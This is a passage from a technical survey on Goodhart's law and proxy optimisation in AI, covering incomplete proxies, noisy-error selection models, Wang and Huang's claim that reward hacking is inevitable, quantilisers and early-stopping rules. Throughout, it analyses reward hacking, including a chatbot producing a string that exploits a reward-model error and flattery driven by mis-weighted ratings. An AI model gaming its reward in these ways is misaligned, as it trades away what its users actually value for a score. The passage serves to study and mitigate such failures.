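Compactness is too weak a condition because it does not imply that true value falls. Suppose the happiness optimiser starts at (2, 2) instead of (3, 3). True value starts at 4 and can rise to 6, at (4, 2), before falling to 4.25 as beauty disappears. The proxy has then been optimised completely, yet true value is slightly higher than at the start. If the floor on beauty were −0.3 instead of 0, true value would end slightly lower than it started. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot determine whether optimising the proxy leaves the world better or worse.

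The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every true objective that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than some level u, then the set of states worth at least u includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded, because a feasible state stays feasible however far a feature is lowered, so it isn't compact.

Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which puts every value between 0 and 1 but keeps all states in the same order. The best state is still the balanced one and optimizing the proxy still drives beauty to zero, but compactness no longer holds. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which gives independent reason to reject them.

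Any theorem about unbounded harm has to exclude bounded objectives, so this objection counts only against treating compactness as a general account of when proxies fail. That account is also doubtful because compactness depends on states below the floors, which no optimiser can reach. Two true objectives can agree about every reachable state and still differ in whether compactness holds.

When compactness fails, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, feasible states have x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Lowering x by one unit lets the optimiser raise y by one unit, which increases true value by one overall. The same state therefore maximises both the proxy and true value, however low the limit on x is set.

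### Conditions for shortfall and net harm

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness, and each gives a milder conclusion.

*Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. By Theorem 1, full optimisation of the proxy puts all the unmentioned features at their floors, so it falls short of the highest true value. Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example from either starting point, because the best state has beauty at 3.32, above its floor.

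*Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the starting state. It requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its floor, and that letting it fall to the floor would leave things worse than at the start, whatever happened to the other features. Combined with Theorem 1, this condition implies net harm relative to the starting state. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the condition holds when the starting state is (3, 3), but not when it is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

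Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might benefit from publishing more papers of slightly lower significance. But if publishing papers with no significance would leave it worse off than it is today, however many it published, then Actual Balance holds and maximising the count will do net harm.

Both conditions also assume less about how precisely we can measure value, since neither requires a numerical scale. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the starting state. Both can hold when true value is bounded.

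However, Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. It states that any world without a certain feature is worse than the present one, and Theorem 1 adds only that the optimiser will remove the feature. The case for net harm therefore depends on whether Actual Balance is true of the situation at hand. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded and there is often some reason for the way things are. That argument is stronger for a working institution than for a dirty house, where the rooms left out of the proxy may already be as dirty as they can get.

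Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the gap between the best feasible state and the proxy's maximum, and *actual proxy loss* as the gap between the starting state and the proxy's maximum. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) when starting from (2, 2). Finding and optimising the true objective would be worthwhile if the owner could do it at a cost of less than 2.40.

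A proxy can also lead to a lopsided state by trading features off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that may do this. It shows that if the feasible states are bounded, some trade-off proxy pushes true value down to a given level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state has a value that low. A state is Pareto-optimal if no feature can rise unless another falls. In Neth's example, the least valuable Pareto-optimal states are the two corners, each with a value of 4.25. Some trade-off proxy therefore does net harm starting from (3, 3), but none does starting from (2, 2). This result concerns whether at least one bad proxy exists, whereas Theorem 1 covers every proxy that leaves out a feature.

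All of Neth's conclusions concern the long run. Theorem 1 describes where the optimisation ends, but the model doesn't specify how it gets there or how fast. A proxy can improve things for years before doing damage, or it can do damage immediately. We would need further assumptions about the optimiser to predict which will happen.

### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that restricting or supervising the optimiser can prevent the loss. The simplest restriction is to freeze the features the proxy leaves out at their starting levels. If the proxy then scores the remaining features exactly as the true objective would, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. From (3, 3), the optimiser would raise happiness to 3.58 and stop. This restriction is hard to apply because the agent must leave many features unchanged without having a list of them.

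The owner can also check the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because the optimiser might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, which gives up features the proxy omits only as much as it must to achieve the gain in the proxy.

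The owner can then build the proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy raises true value. At (1, 4), a small amount of budget adds eight times as much value when spent on happiness as when spent on beauty, so happiness is a good proxy. When the world reaches (3.32, 3.32), the two sensitivities are equal and the proxy is no longer safe. The owner has to replace it before then, and the optimiser must not change the world faster than the owner can react.

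The owner can combine the two approaches by freezing most features and repeatedly making a proxy out of the most and least sensitive ones. This process converges on the best feasible state. The proof assumes compactness and diminishing returns.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the information this requires. The owner has to be able to measure every feature, since the next proxy may need any of them, and has to measure true value to work out the sensitivities.

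He suggests a less demanding rule, "chill optimization", in which the owner builds the best available proxy, has it optimised until true value starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better one. The owner needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Researchers have proposed a similar rule, early stopping, for reinforcement learning. In the happiness example, an efficient optimiser that started at (3, 3) would stop at a value of 6.58, and one that started at (2, 2) would stop at 6. Both are much better than 4.25, though neither reaches the best possible value of 6.64.

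Even this rule may be hard to follow, because the effects of optimisation can be delayed and true value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. The rule also depends on the AI system letting people switch it off.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts long before it arose in AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure. The critics argued that a fixed wage would be better.

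Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the critics can be right. In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and care, which the homeowner cannot. The job is worthless if the contractor ignores the unmeasured qualities. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, but prefers whichever activity pays more.

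Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all their attention into speed, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how they divide their attention and is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions. The best contract of the kind considered here therefore has no bonus, even if the measure of timeliness is quite accurate.

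This depends on the two activities competing for attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the best bonus for test scores would be larger than if the activities were independent. Employers can also address the problem by assigning the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or by restricting the activities that compete with the unmeasured work.

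Weakening all incentives is not always the best response. The economics paper *misaligned agents* (2026) studies managers whose only task is to allocate resources, so the employer cannot split the job. Compared with a firm with a perfectly aligned manager, a firm with a misaligned one weakens incentives further on the poorly measured dimension and strengthens them on the well-measured one.

### Wang and Huang's version for AI

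Wang and Huang base their claim that reward hacking is inevitable on a multitask model of AI systems. They start from four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and tone.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.

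The proof also needs an assumption about what the agent maximises. Let w_i be the true worth of quality i and r_i the weight that the evaluation gives it. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if quality i had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The *alignment gap*, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. Near 0, the agent optimizes almost entirely for what the designer wants, and near 1, almost entirely for the score. Each quality improves with effort, but with diminishing returns.

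Their Proposition 1 is that the agent puts no more effort than would be best into qualities the proxy doesn't cover, and usually less, and that true value is lower than it could have been. This happens because the uncovered qualities lose part of their weight and gain nothing in return, so effort moves to the covered ones.

Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The total effort is 1. Only the first quality earns reward, with a reward weight of 1, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The agent then acts as if the qualities had weights of 1 and 0.5. It spends 0.8 of its effort on the first and 0.2 on the second, although an equal split would be best. True value falls from 1.414 to 1.342, a loss of about 5%.

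The loss would be about 0.1% with an alignment gap of 0.1, about 23% with a gap of 0.9, and 29% for an agent that cared only about the score. The agent still produces something of value in all these cases, so the proposition establishes a shortfall but not net harm compared with doing nothing.

The proposition also needs a condition that its statement omits. The proof works if the first bit of effort on any quality is extremely productive, so that the best plan gives every quality some attention. Otherwise the loss can be zero. Suppose each quality equals ln(1 + effort), the true weights are 3 and 1, and the budget is again 1. If all the effort goes to the first quality, the last bit is still worth 1.5 times as much as the first bit spent on the second would be. The best plan therefore ignores the second quality, so in Neth's terms Minimal Balance fails. An agent rewarded only for the first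 quality follows the same plan, and the loss is zero.

### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools. Their fifth axiom is that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add one too, because one tool's output may be a bad input for another. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050.

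So if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered share goes to zero. That part of their Proposition 2 follows from the assumptions. They also claim that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage, citing Proposition 1 to show that lower coverage means more distortion. But Proposition 1 doesn't compare different levels of coverage, and lower coverage doesn't always mean more distortion.

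A counterexample has one covered quality with a weight of 1 and 99 uncovered ones with a weight of 0.01 each, with the same square-root outputs and alignment gap of 0.5. The evaluation covers 1% of the qualities and the loss is about 0.1%, whereas in the example with two equal qualities it covered 50% and the loss was about 5%. The loss depends on how much the uncovered qualities matter, which their number doesn't measure. To prove that more tools make things worse, one would have to show that the interactions between tools don't become less important as their number grows.

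### Does finite evaluation make distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang's proof relies on some qualities receiving no reward weight. This condition is stronger than their second axiom, which sounds undeniable and requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality. Because they don't restrict how the evaluation compresses quality, an evaluation can satisfy the axiom and still give every quality some weight.

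In the example with two equal qualities, suppose the evaluator reports a single score equal to their sum. The axiom holds because the score has one dimension and quality has two. The score also equals the true value, so an agent that maximises it splits its effort equally and loses nothing, whatever its alignment gap.

Wang and Huang anticipate an objection of this kind, that one model could evaluate a whole piece of work at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so the agent can improve in only one direction and every other direction is uncontrolled. A single score does discard information, but one direction is enough when the score equals the true value, because any change that leaves the score the same also leaves the true value the same.

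The reply also uses "the number of evaluated dimensions" to mean the number of figures that the evaluator reports, whereas in Proposition 1 it means the number of qualities that earn reward. The agent in Proposition 1 maximises a single weighted total, so counting reported figures would give every evaluation in the model one dimension, however many qualities it covers.

A better reply is that real evaluators cannot produce the right total, because they cannot detect some of the qualities that matter. This is often true, but it depends on the evaluator and does not follow from evaluators being finite. Wang and Huang's own *distortion index* is more useful. It divides the weight the agent acts on for each quality by that quality's true weight, and so predicts which qualities will get too much effort. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than they should, the index predicts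 flattery, even though the evaluation covers both accuracy and user satisfaction.

Economists have also worked out how much a wrongly weighted score costs. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they carry. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, builds on Baker's work to calculate the share of the best possible surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, that a measure can achieve. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the tasks don't affect one another and the cost of each rises with the square of effort, the share is

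$$\cos^2\beta = \frac{(d \cdot y)^2}{(d \cdot d)(y \cdot y)},$$

where d lists the true weights, y lists the weights in the measure, and β is the angle between them.

When two qualities are equally valuable, a measure that counts only one yields 50% of the best possible surplus. A measure that counts one fully and the other at half its proper weight yields 90%, and one that counts both equally yields 100%. Leaving out one of ten equally valuable qualities also yields 90%. Each measure is a single number, so the differences come entirely from the weights.

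Budde also shows that the weights are not enough when tasks interact, because the outcome depends on the effort that the measure produces. In his example of complementary tasks, work on one makes the other easier, so rewarding one also encourages effort on the other. By his formula, a measure that leaves out one of two equally valuable qualities then achieves 75% of the best surplus instead of 50%.

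## How hard can a noisy proxy be pushed before it stops helping?

A proxy can reflect everything that matters and still be inaccurate. Suppose a funder ranks grant proposals by scores from reviewers who value exactly what the funder values but misjudge some proposals. Funding the top tenth should beat funding at random, but the highest scores may result more from lucky errors than from merit, so the funder has to decide how selective to be.

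The usual model of this problem is

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where M is the measure (the proxy), G is the goal (the true value) and ξ is the error. Optimisation means discarding every option whose M is below a threshold and choosing at random from the rest. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation, and we want to know what it does to the average G of the options that survive. The model treats an optimiser as a filter on existing options, which is close to best-of-n selection but only a rough picture of training.

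### What the model covers

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal:

- *Regressional*: choosing options with a high measure also chooses options with a high error.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.
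- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who rewrites the grades makes them useless as a sign of learning.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the measure for their own ends. According to a story about colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Selection by threshold can produce only the regressional and extremal kinds. The causal and adversarial kinds require someone to change the world rather than just choose among existing options. If the error is also independent of the goal, meaning that an error of any given size is equally likely for good and bad options, only the regressional kind remains.

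Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", meaning that a high score overstates the true value. In the same passage, they expect options above the threshold to have a higher true value than options in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise reads them as not implying that every proxy becomes harmful.

### Normal errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between M and G among the top share α of options, as α shrinks. They call it *weak* Goodhart when this correlation goes to zero and *strong* Goodhart when it becomes negative. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the goal and the error are independent and normal, they prove that the correlation eventually shrinks roughly as

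$$\rho_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}.$$

Pushing a noisy proxy harder does no harm when the true value and the error are independent normal variables with the same spread. Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By symmetry, G and ξ each account for half of any given M on average, so every extra unit of M raises the expected G by half a unit, however high M already is.

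| Share kept | Average M | Average G | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top millionth | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.18 |

The correlation falls because the surviving options' scores are bunched just above the threshold while their true values still vary, so the score is a poor guide to which survivor is best. But raising the threshold still increases the survivors' average G, without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe weak Goodhart as when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal. The normal case counts as weak by their correlation test, even though further optimisation never becomes useless.

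### Exponential and power-law errors

The outcome changes when large errors are more common. Suppose true merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case, the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1. In the other, it follows a power law, with a minimum of 0.2 and a probability of (0.2/x)⁴ of exceeding any larger value x. The overall correlation between score and merit is close to 0.95 in both cases.

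| Share kept | Average merit, exponential error | Average merit, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 17% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 9% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Top 0.05% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Top 0.0004% | 0.90 | 0.57 |

With exponential error, the average merit of the surviving proposals levels off as the threshold rises. A proposal of merit g clears a threshold m only if its error exceeds m − g. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it further divides every proposal's chance of surviving by the same factor, so the mix of survivors stays the same. The best proposals remain about 22,000 times as likely to survive as the worst.

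With power-law error, that advantage disappears as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1.2, the best proposals are about 1,300 times as likely to survive as the worst. At a threshold of 5, they are only 2.4 times as likely, because a proposal needs an enormous error to survive and a little extra merit hardly helps. Average merit therefore falls back towards 0.5, its level without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and merit among the top options turns negative in this kind of case. Under a power law, an error that must exceed some level exceeds it by an average amount proportional to that level. Among proposals that pass a threshold of 2, those with no merit exceed it by 0.67 on average and those with perfect merit by 0.33, so the highest scores tend to go to the worse proposals. For some power laws, the correlation can fall to about −0.5.

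Power-law errors can also be harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options goes to 1 as selection gets stricter. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs whose value far exceeds any reviewer's mistake should therefore be as selective as possible.

A general theorem, proved by Efron in 1965 and presented in the review article *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), covers many of the safe cases. It applies to independent variables with *log-concave* densities, meaning densities whose logarithm never curves upwards. Normal, uniform and exponential densities qualify, but power laws do not, because their tails are not log-concave. When the variables qualify, a higher sum never means a lower expected value for any of them, so a higher score never means lower expected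 merit. The result for merit requires only the error to be log-concave, whatever the goal's distribution, because raising the threshold then never reduces the better options' relative advantage.

### A rule of thumb and its range

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of options than α = ε. With independent error, ε follows from the overall correlation ρ between measure and goal:

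$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the funder should then keep at least about the top half of the proposals. With a correlation of 0.99, it can keep as few as about the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These numbers apply to a bounded goal with power-law error, and even then they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. In the power-law example, ε is about 0.33, so under the rule, one shouldn't keep less than the top third. But average merit kept rising until only the top 9% remained. Most of the difference arises because the paper's constants don't correctly account for the variance of merit, which is 1/12 when merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

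For other distributions, the rule can be wrong by far more. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots, where both the goal and the error follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the decline starts at about one option in four million. The rule would put it at one in 256. With exponential error, there is no decline.

For normal variables, they consider the measure essentially fine as long as the fraction selected stays above a different limit, exp(−1/(2ε²)). That limit is the top 12% for a correlation of 0.9 and about one option in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. Average true value keeps rising under stricter selection, so the limit doesn't mark the start of harm. When the overall correlation is 0.9, it is still about 0.66 among the top 12%.

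### Independent error never does net harm

If a proxy's error is independent of merit, selecting by the proxy cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix, gives a short proof. Before selection, proposals with a given error x have the same average merit as all proposals, because error and merit are independent. The threshold m removes those with merit below m − x, and removing the worst members of a group cannot lower its average. This is true for every x, so the average merit of all the survivors is at least as high as the average before selection.

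With independent error, this model can prove a shortfall but not that selecting on the proxy is worse than choosing at random. Strict selection can still be worse than moderate selection. In the power-law example, a funder who moves from the top 9% to the top 0.05% lowers average merit from 0.91 to 0.71.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose main subject is training under a penalty for moving far from a starting policy, also prove two general theorems about threshold selection with independent error. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which extreme selection achieves nothing:

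- The error is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by a sufficient margin.

Average true value then returns to what it would be without selection. Their Theorem 6 proves that average true value instead grows without limit if the error's tail thins faster than any exponential, without large jumps, and true value itself has no upper limit.

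*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that introduces these results, explains the difference by how a high total of merit and error is most likely to arise. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Each further standard deviation reduces the probability by a larger factor, so a high total most likely combines some merit with some error. With heavy tails, going further out reduces the probability relatively little, so a high total most likely comes from one extreme value. If the error has the heavier tail, that value is almost always the error.

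Theorem 5 also bears on a puzzle that El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open. In their numerical calculations with a bounded goal and log-normal error, true value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. The theorem applies here because log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no upper tail, so true value must eventually fall back to the average after any second rise.

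One commenter on the post objected to calling this outcome "catastrophic", since an optimiser that ends up where it began has done no damage. The writers replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for losing a skill entirely. They added that the starting point may be bad. If alignment training leaves a chatbot no better than before, its developer has a serious problem.

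### When error depends on the goal

Independence is the model's least realistic assumption. Another commenter gave the example of using smiling faces to measure happiness. People ordinarily smile when they are happy, but a world with the most smiling faces might be full of imitations, and the measure would then have nothing to do with happiness. In such cases, known as extremal Goodhart, the error depends on the kind of option being measured.

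Dependence changes surprisingly little if the goal and the error are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is normal. The expected goal is then a straight line in the measure:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,\bigl(m - \mathbb{E}[M]\bigr).$$

A measure M that is positively correlated with the goal G before selection therefore keeps helping however hard it is pushed. If the correlation is negative, expected G falls without limit as selection on M increases. For example, suppose G has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. Each extra unit of M then lowers expected G by a quarter of a unit. This light-tailed error does far more damage than an independent power-law error, which at worst brings expected G back to its average. But the damage is easy to foresee, because the correlation between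 M and G is about −0.35 before any selection.

Outside the jointly normal case, a good measure can fail without such a warning. Kwa and colleagues start from a goal with variance 1 and an independent error with variance 4, both normal. Average true value then grows without limit as selection gets stricter. Next, they remove the error for every option whose true value is outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes the measure more accurate, but average true value no longer grows without limit. An option now needs either a very high true value or a large error to reach a very high score, and the large error is much more likely, so nearly all the selected options come from inside the range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average true value as 0, but it works out to 1, because options at the top of the range need slightly less error than the others. Selection therefore still beats a random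 choice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The goal's value has no lower limit, and very bad options are exponentially rare. The measure is unbiased, since its error averages zero at every level of the goal, and the error's variance is also the same at every level. But the worse the option, the heavier the tail of its error. When the threshold is high enough, the options that pass are therefore mainly the worst ones, and their expected value falls without limit as the threshold rises.

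This proves that the harm is unbounded, but by a rough calculation the typical survivor's value falls only as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. If the goal's standard deviation is 1, the threshold would have to be around 10⁵² times the typical error to bring that value down to −10. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that for any goal distribution with a finite mean and no lower bound, some unbiased error makes strong selection worse than chance.

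Feedback between a system and its users could produce dependence in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The measure used to score algorithms underestimates this effect but is otherwise correct, and its correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommenders.

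Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true performance in language models too. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which would prevent true performance from falling under continued optimisation if the errors were independent of it. Yet earlier experiments with small reward models had found such a fall. Dependence is not always harmful, though. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$* (2017) extends Efron's guarantee to some pairs of variables that are neither independent nor log-concave.

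### Is strong Goodhart the default?

Maier and colleagues rely on these results when they say that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They take their mathematics from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from a 2025 follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi that drops the independence assumption. They prove no new theorem about Goodhart's law, and they acknowledge that the existing proofs cover specific families of distributions.

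The step from those families to AI systems in general is informal. Maier and colleagues argue that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely for AI systems because the proxy leaves many dimensions of behaviour unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them.

The first premise is false as stated. Exponential error has a heavier tail than a bounded goal, yet true value levels off and never declines. A normal error with ten times the goal's standard deviation also has a heavier tail, yet each unit of the proxy M still adds about 0.01 units of the goal G, however large M gets. The second premise gives a reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't show which tail is heavier, because true value also depends on many dimensions. And if error and goal are dependent, as they probably are in AI systems, comparing their tails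 isn't enough to determine what happens to true value.

Maier and colleagues have better support for their claim that nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will stop helping. In the table for exponential and power-law errors, the two columns are almost identical down to the top 9%, and one starts to fall only under stricter selection. Someone who had observed only moderate selection could not tell which case applied. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should set a principled limit on optimisation.

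The funder in that table would lose almost nothing under such a limit. Stopping at the top 9% gives an average merit of 0.90 or 0.91, close to the highest value in either column. But with two standard normal variables, stopping at the top 10% gives an average true value of 1.24, compared with 3.50 for selecting the top millionth. Whether a limit prevents harm or gives up a benefit depends on the same unknown tails and dependence.

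## Which guarantees hold when optimisation is limited or errors are bounded?

If a proxy's value for every policy is within e of the true value, then fully optimising the proxy loses at most 2e of true value, however strong the optimiser. Let J be the true value and Ĵ the proxy value, and let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one with the highest proxy value. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - e \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - e \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

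The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. The loss can be as large as 2e. For example, suppose two plans are worth 10 and 8, and the proxy underrates the first by 1 and overrates the second by 1. Both plans then score 9, so the optimiser may choose the worse one and lose 2.

The same steps work with a reference policy in place of π*. If the optimised policy's proxy score exceeds the reference policy's by more than 2e, its true value is higher too.

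Small errors in the reward for each step can add up. If each reward is off by at most c and the discount factor is γ, a policy's expected return can be off by as much as c/(1 − γ). Optimising the erroneous reward can lose up to twice that much true return, or 200c when γ = 0.99.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound requires the proxy to be accurate for every policy, including those nobody has tried. Laidlaw and colleagues reject it as a basis for defining reward hacking because in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. A developer who learns a reward from data usually knows only the average error on a sample of behaviour, which can be low even when some errors are enormous.

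Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, worth 10, and half are poor, worth 0. About once in a million times, it produces a string of text that is worth 0 but the reward model scores at 100. The reward model scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.0001. An unrestricted optimiser nevertheless produces the string every time, and the average true value falls from 5 to 0. The 2e bound doesn't rule this out, because the largest error is 100 and the bound therefore allows a loss of 200.

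*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that a learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to high regret when a system optimises it.

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons that record which of two answers a person prefers, but not by how much. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, argue that the reward model's error can therefore grow without bound even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly. Some of that error is harmless, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question does not change which answer is chosen.

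### Quantilisers

One response is to keep the proxy but optimise it less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

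The quantiliser draws from a set that has probability q under the base distribution, so it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, whatever the harm consists of. If an action drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a million, one drawn by a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so with probability at most one in 10,000. The probability reaches that limit when all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%.

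The chatbot is such a case, because the bad string has the highest score. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 produces that string once in 10,000 times and gives a good answer otherwise, so true value rises from 5 to 9.999. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

Taylor showed that quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. *When to use quantilization* explains that the result assumes whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse than it looks. The base must also rarely produce the mistakes that the proxy does not penalise. In other words, a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not forget the ones the teacher often commits.

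A lower limit on the probability of disaster means lower average performance. If proxy scores under the base distribution are normally distributed and accurate, choosing from the top 1% gives an average score 2.67 standard deviations above the base distribution's average. Choosing from the top 0.01% increases this to 3.96, but raises the limit on the probability of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

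The guarantee also depends on how safe the base is. If people cause the disaster once in 100 tries, the limit for q = 0.01 is 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The same factor of 1/q limits how often the quantiliser takes very good actions. If a working cancer treatment comes up once in a billion draws from the base, the quantiliser produces one at most once in ten million.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilises each decision separately can multiply the probability of a sequence by 1/q at every step. With q = 0.01, a disaster that takes three particular steps can become a million times as likely, rather than a hundred times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to repeated decisions under an assumption that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

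### Stopping before true value falls

A quantiliser limits optimisation by a fixed amount. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a stopping rule can instead use what happens during training. It represents each policy as a point given by its visit counts, and each reward as a direction. The points fill a solid with many flat faces.

A simpler plan space shows the effect of the boundaries. A robot has six hours to work. Mopping a floor takes two hours, and arranging the cushions in a room takes one. The owner cares only about mopped floors, but the proxy counts mopped floors and cushioned rooms equally. The optimiser starts with a plan to do nothing and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

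| Floors mopped | Rooms with cushions arranged | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

At first the robot does more of both jobs, which raises true value. At two of each, it runs out of time. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up one floor for every two rooms of cushions, so true value falls.

The proxy and the true reward here point 45 degrees apart. In general, if the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, true value rises at first. Each wall the path meets then turns it further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true value more likely. The angle ignores any part of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, so an angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

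Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows an upper limit θ on this angle. They prove that some true reward within the limit gets worse between two successive policies exactly when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy value}}{\text{distance between the visit counts}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's reward vector}.$$

Training should stop as soon as the next step meets this condition. In the example, the right-hand side is 1. The robot gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 as it slides along the wall, so the rule stops it at two floors and two rooms.

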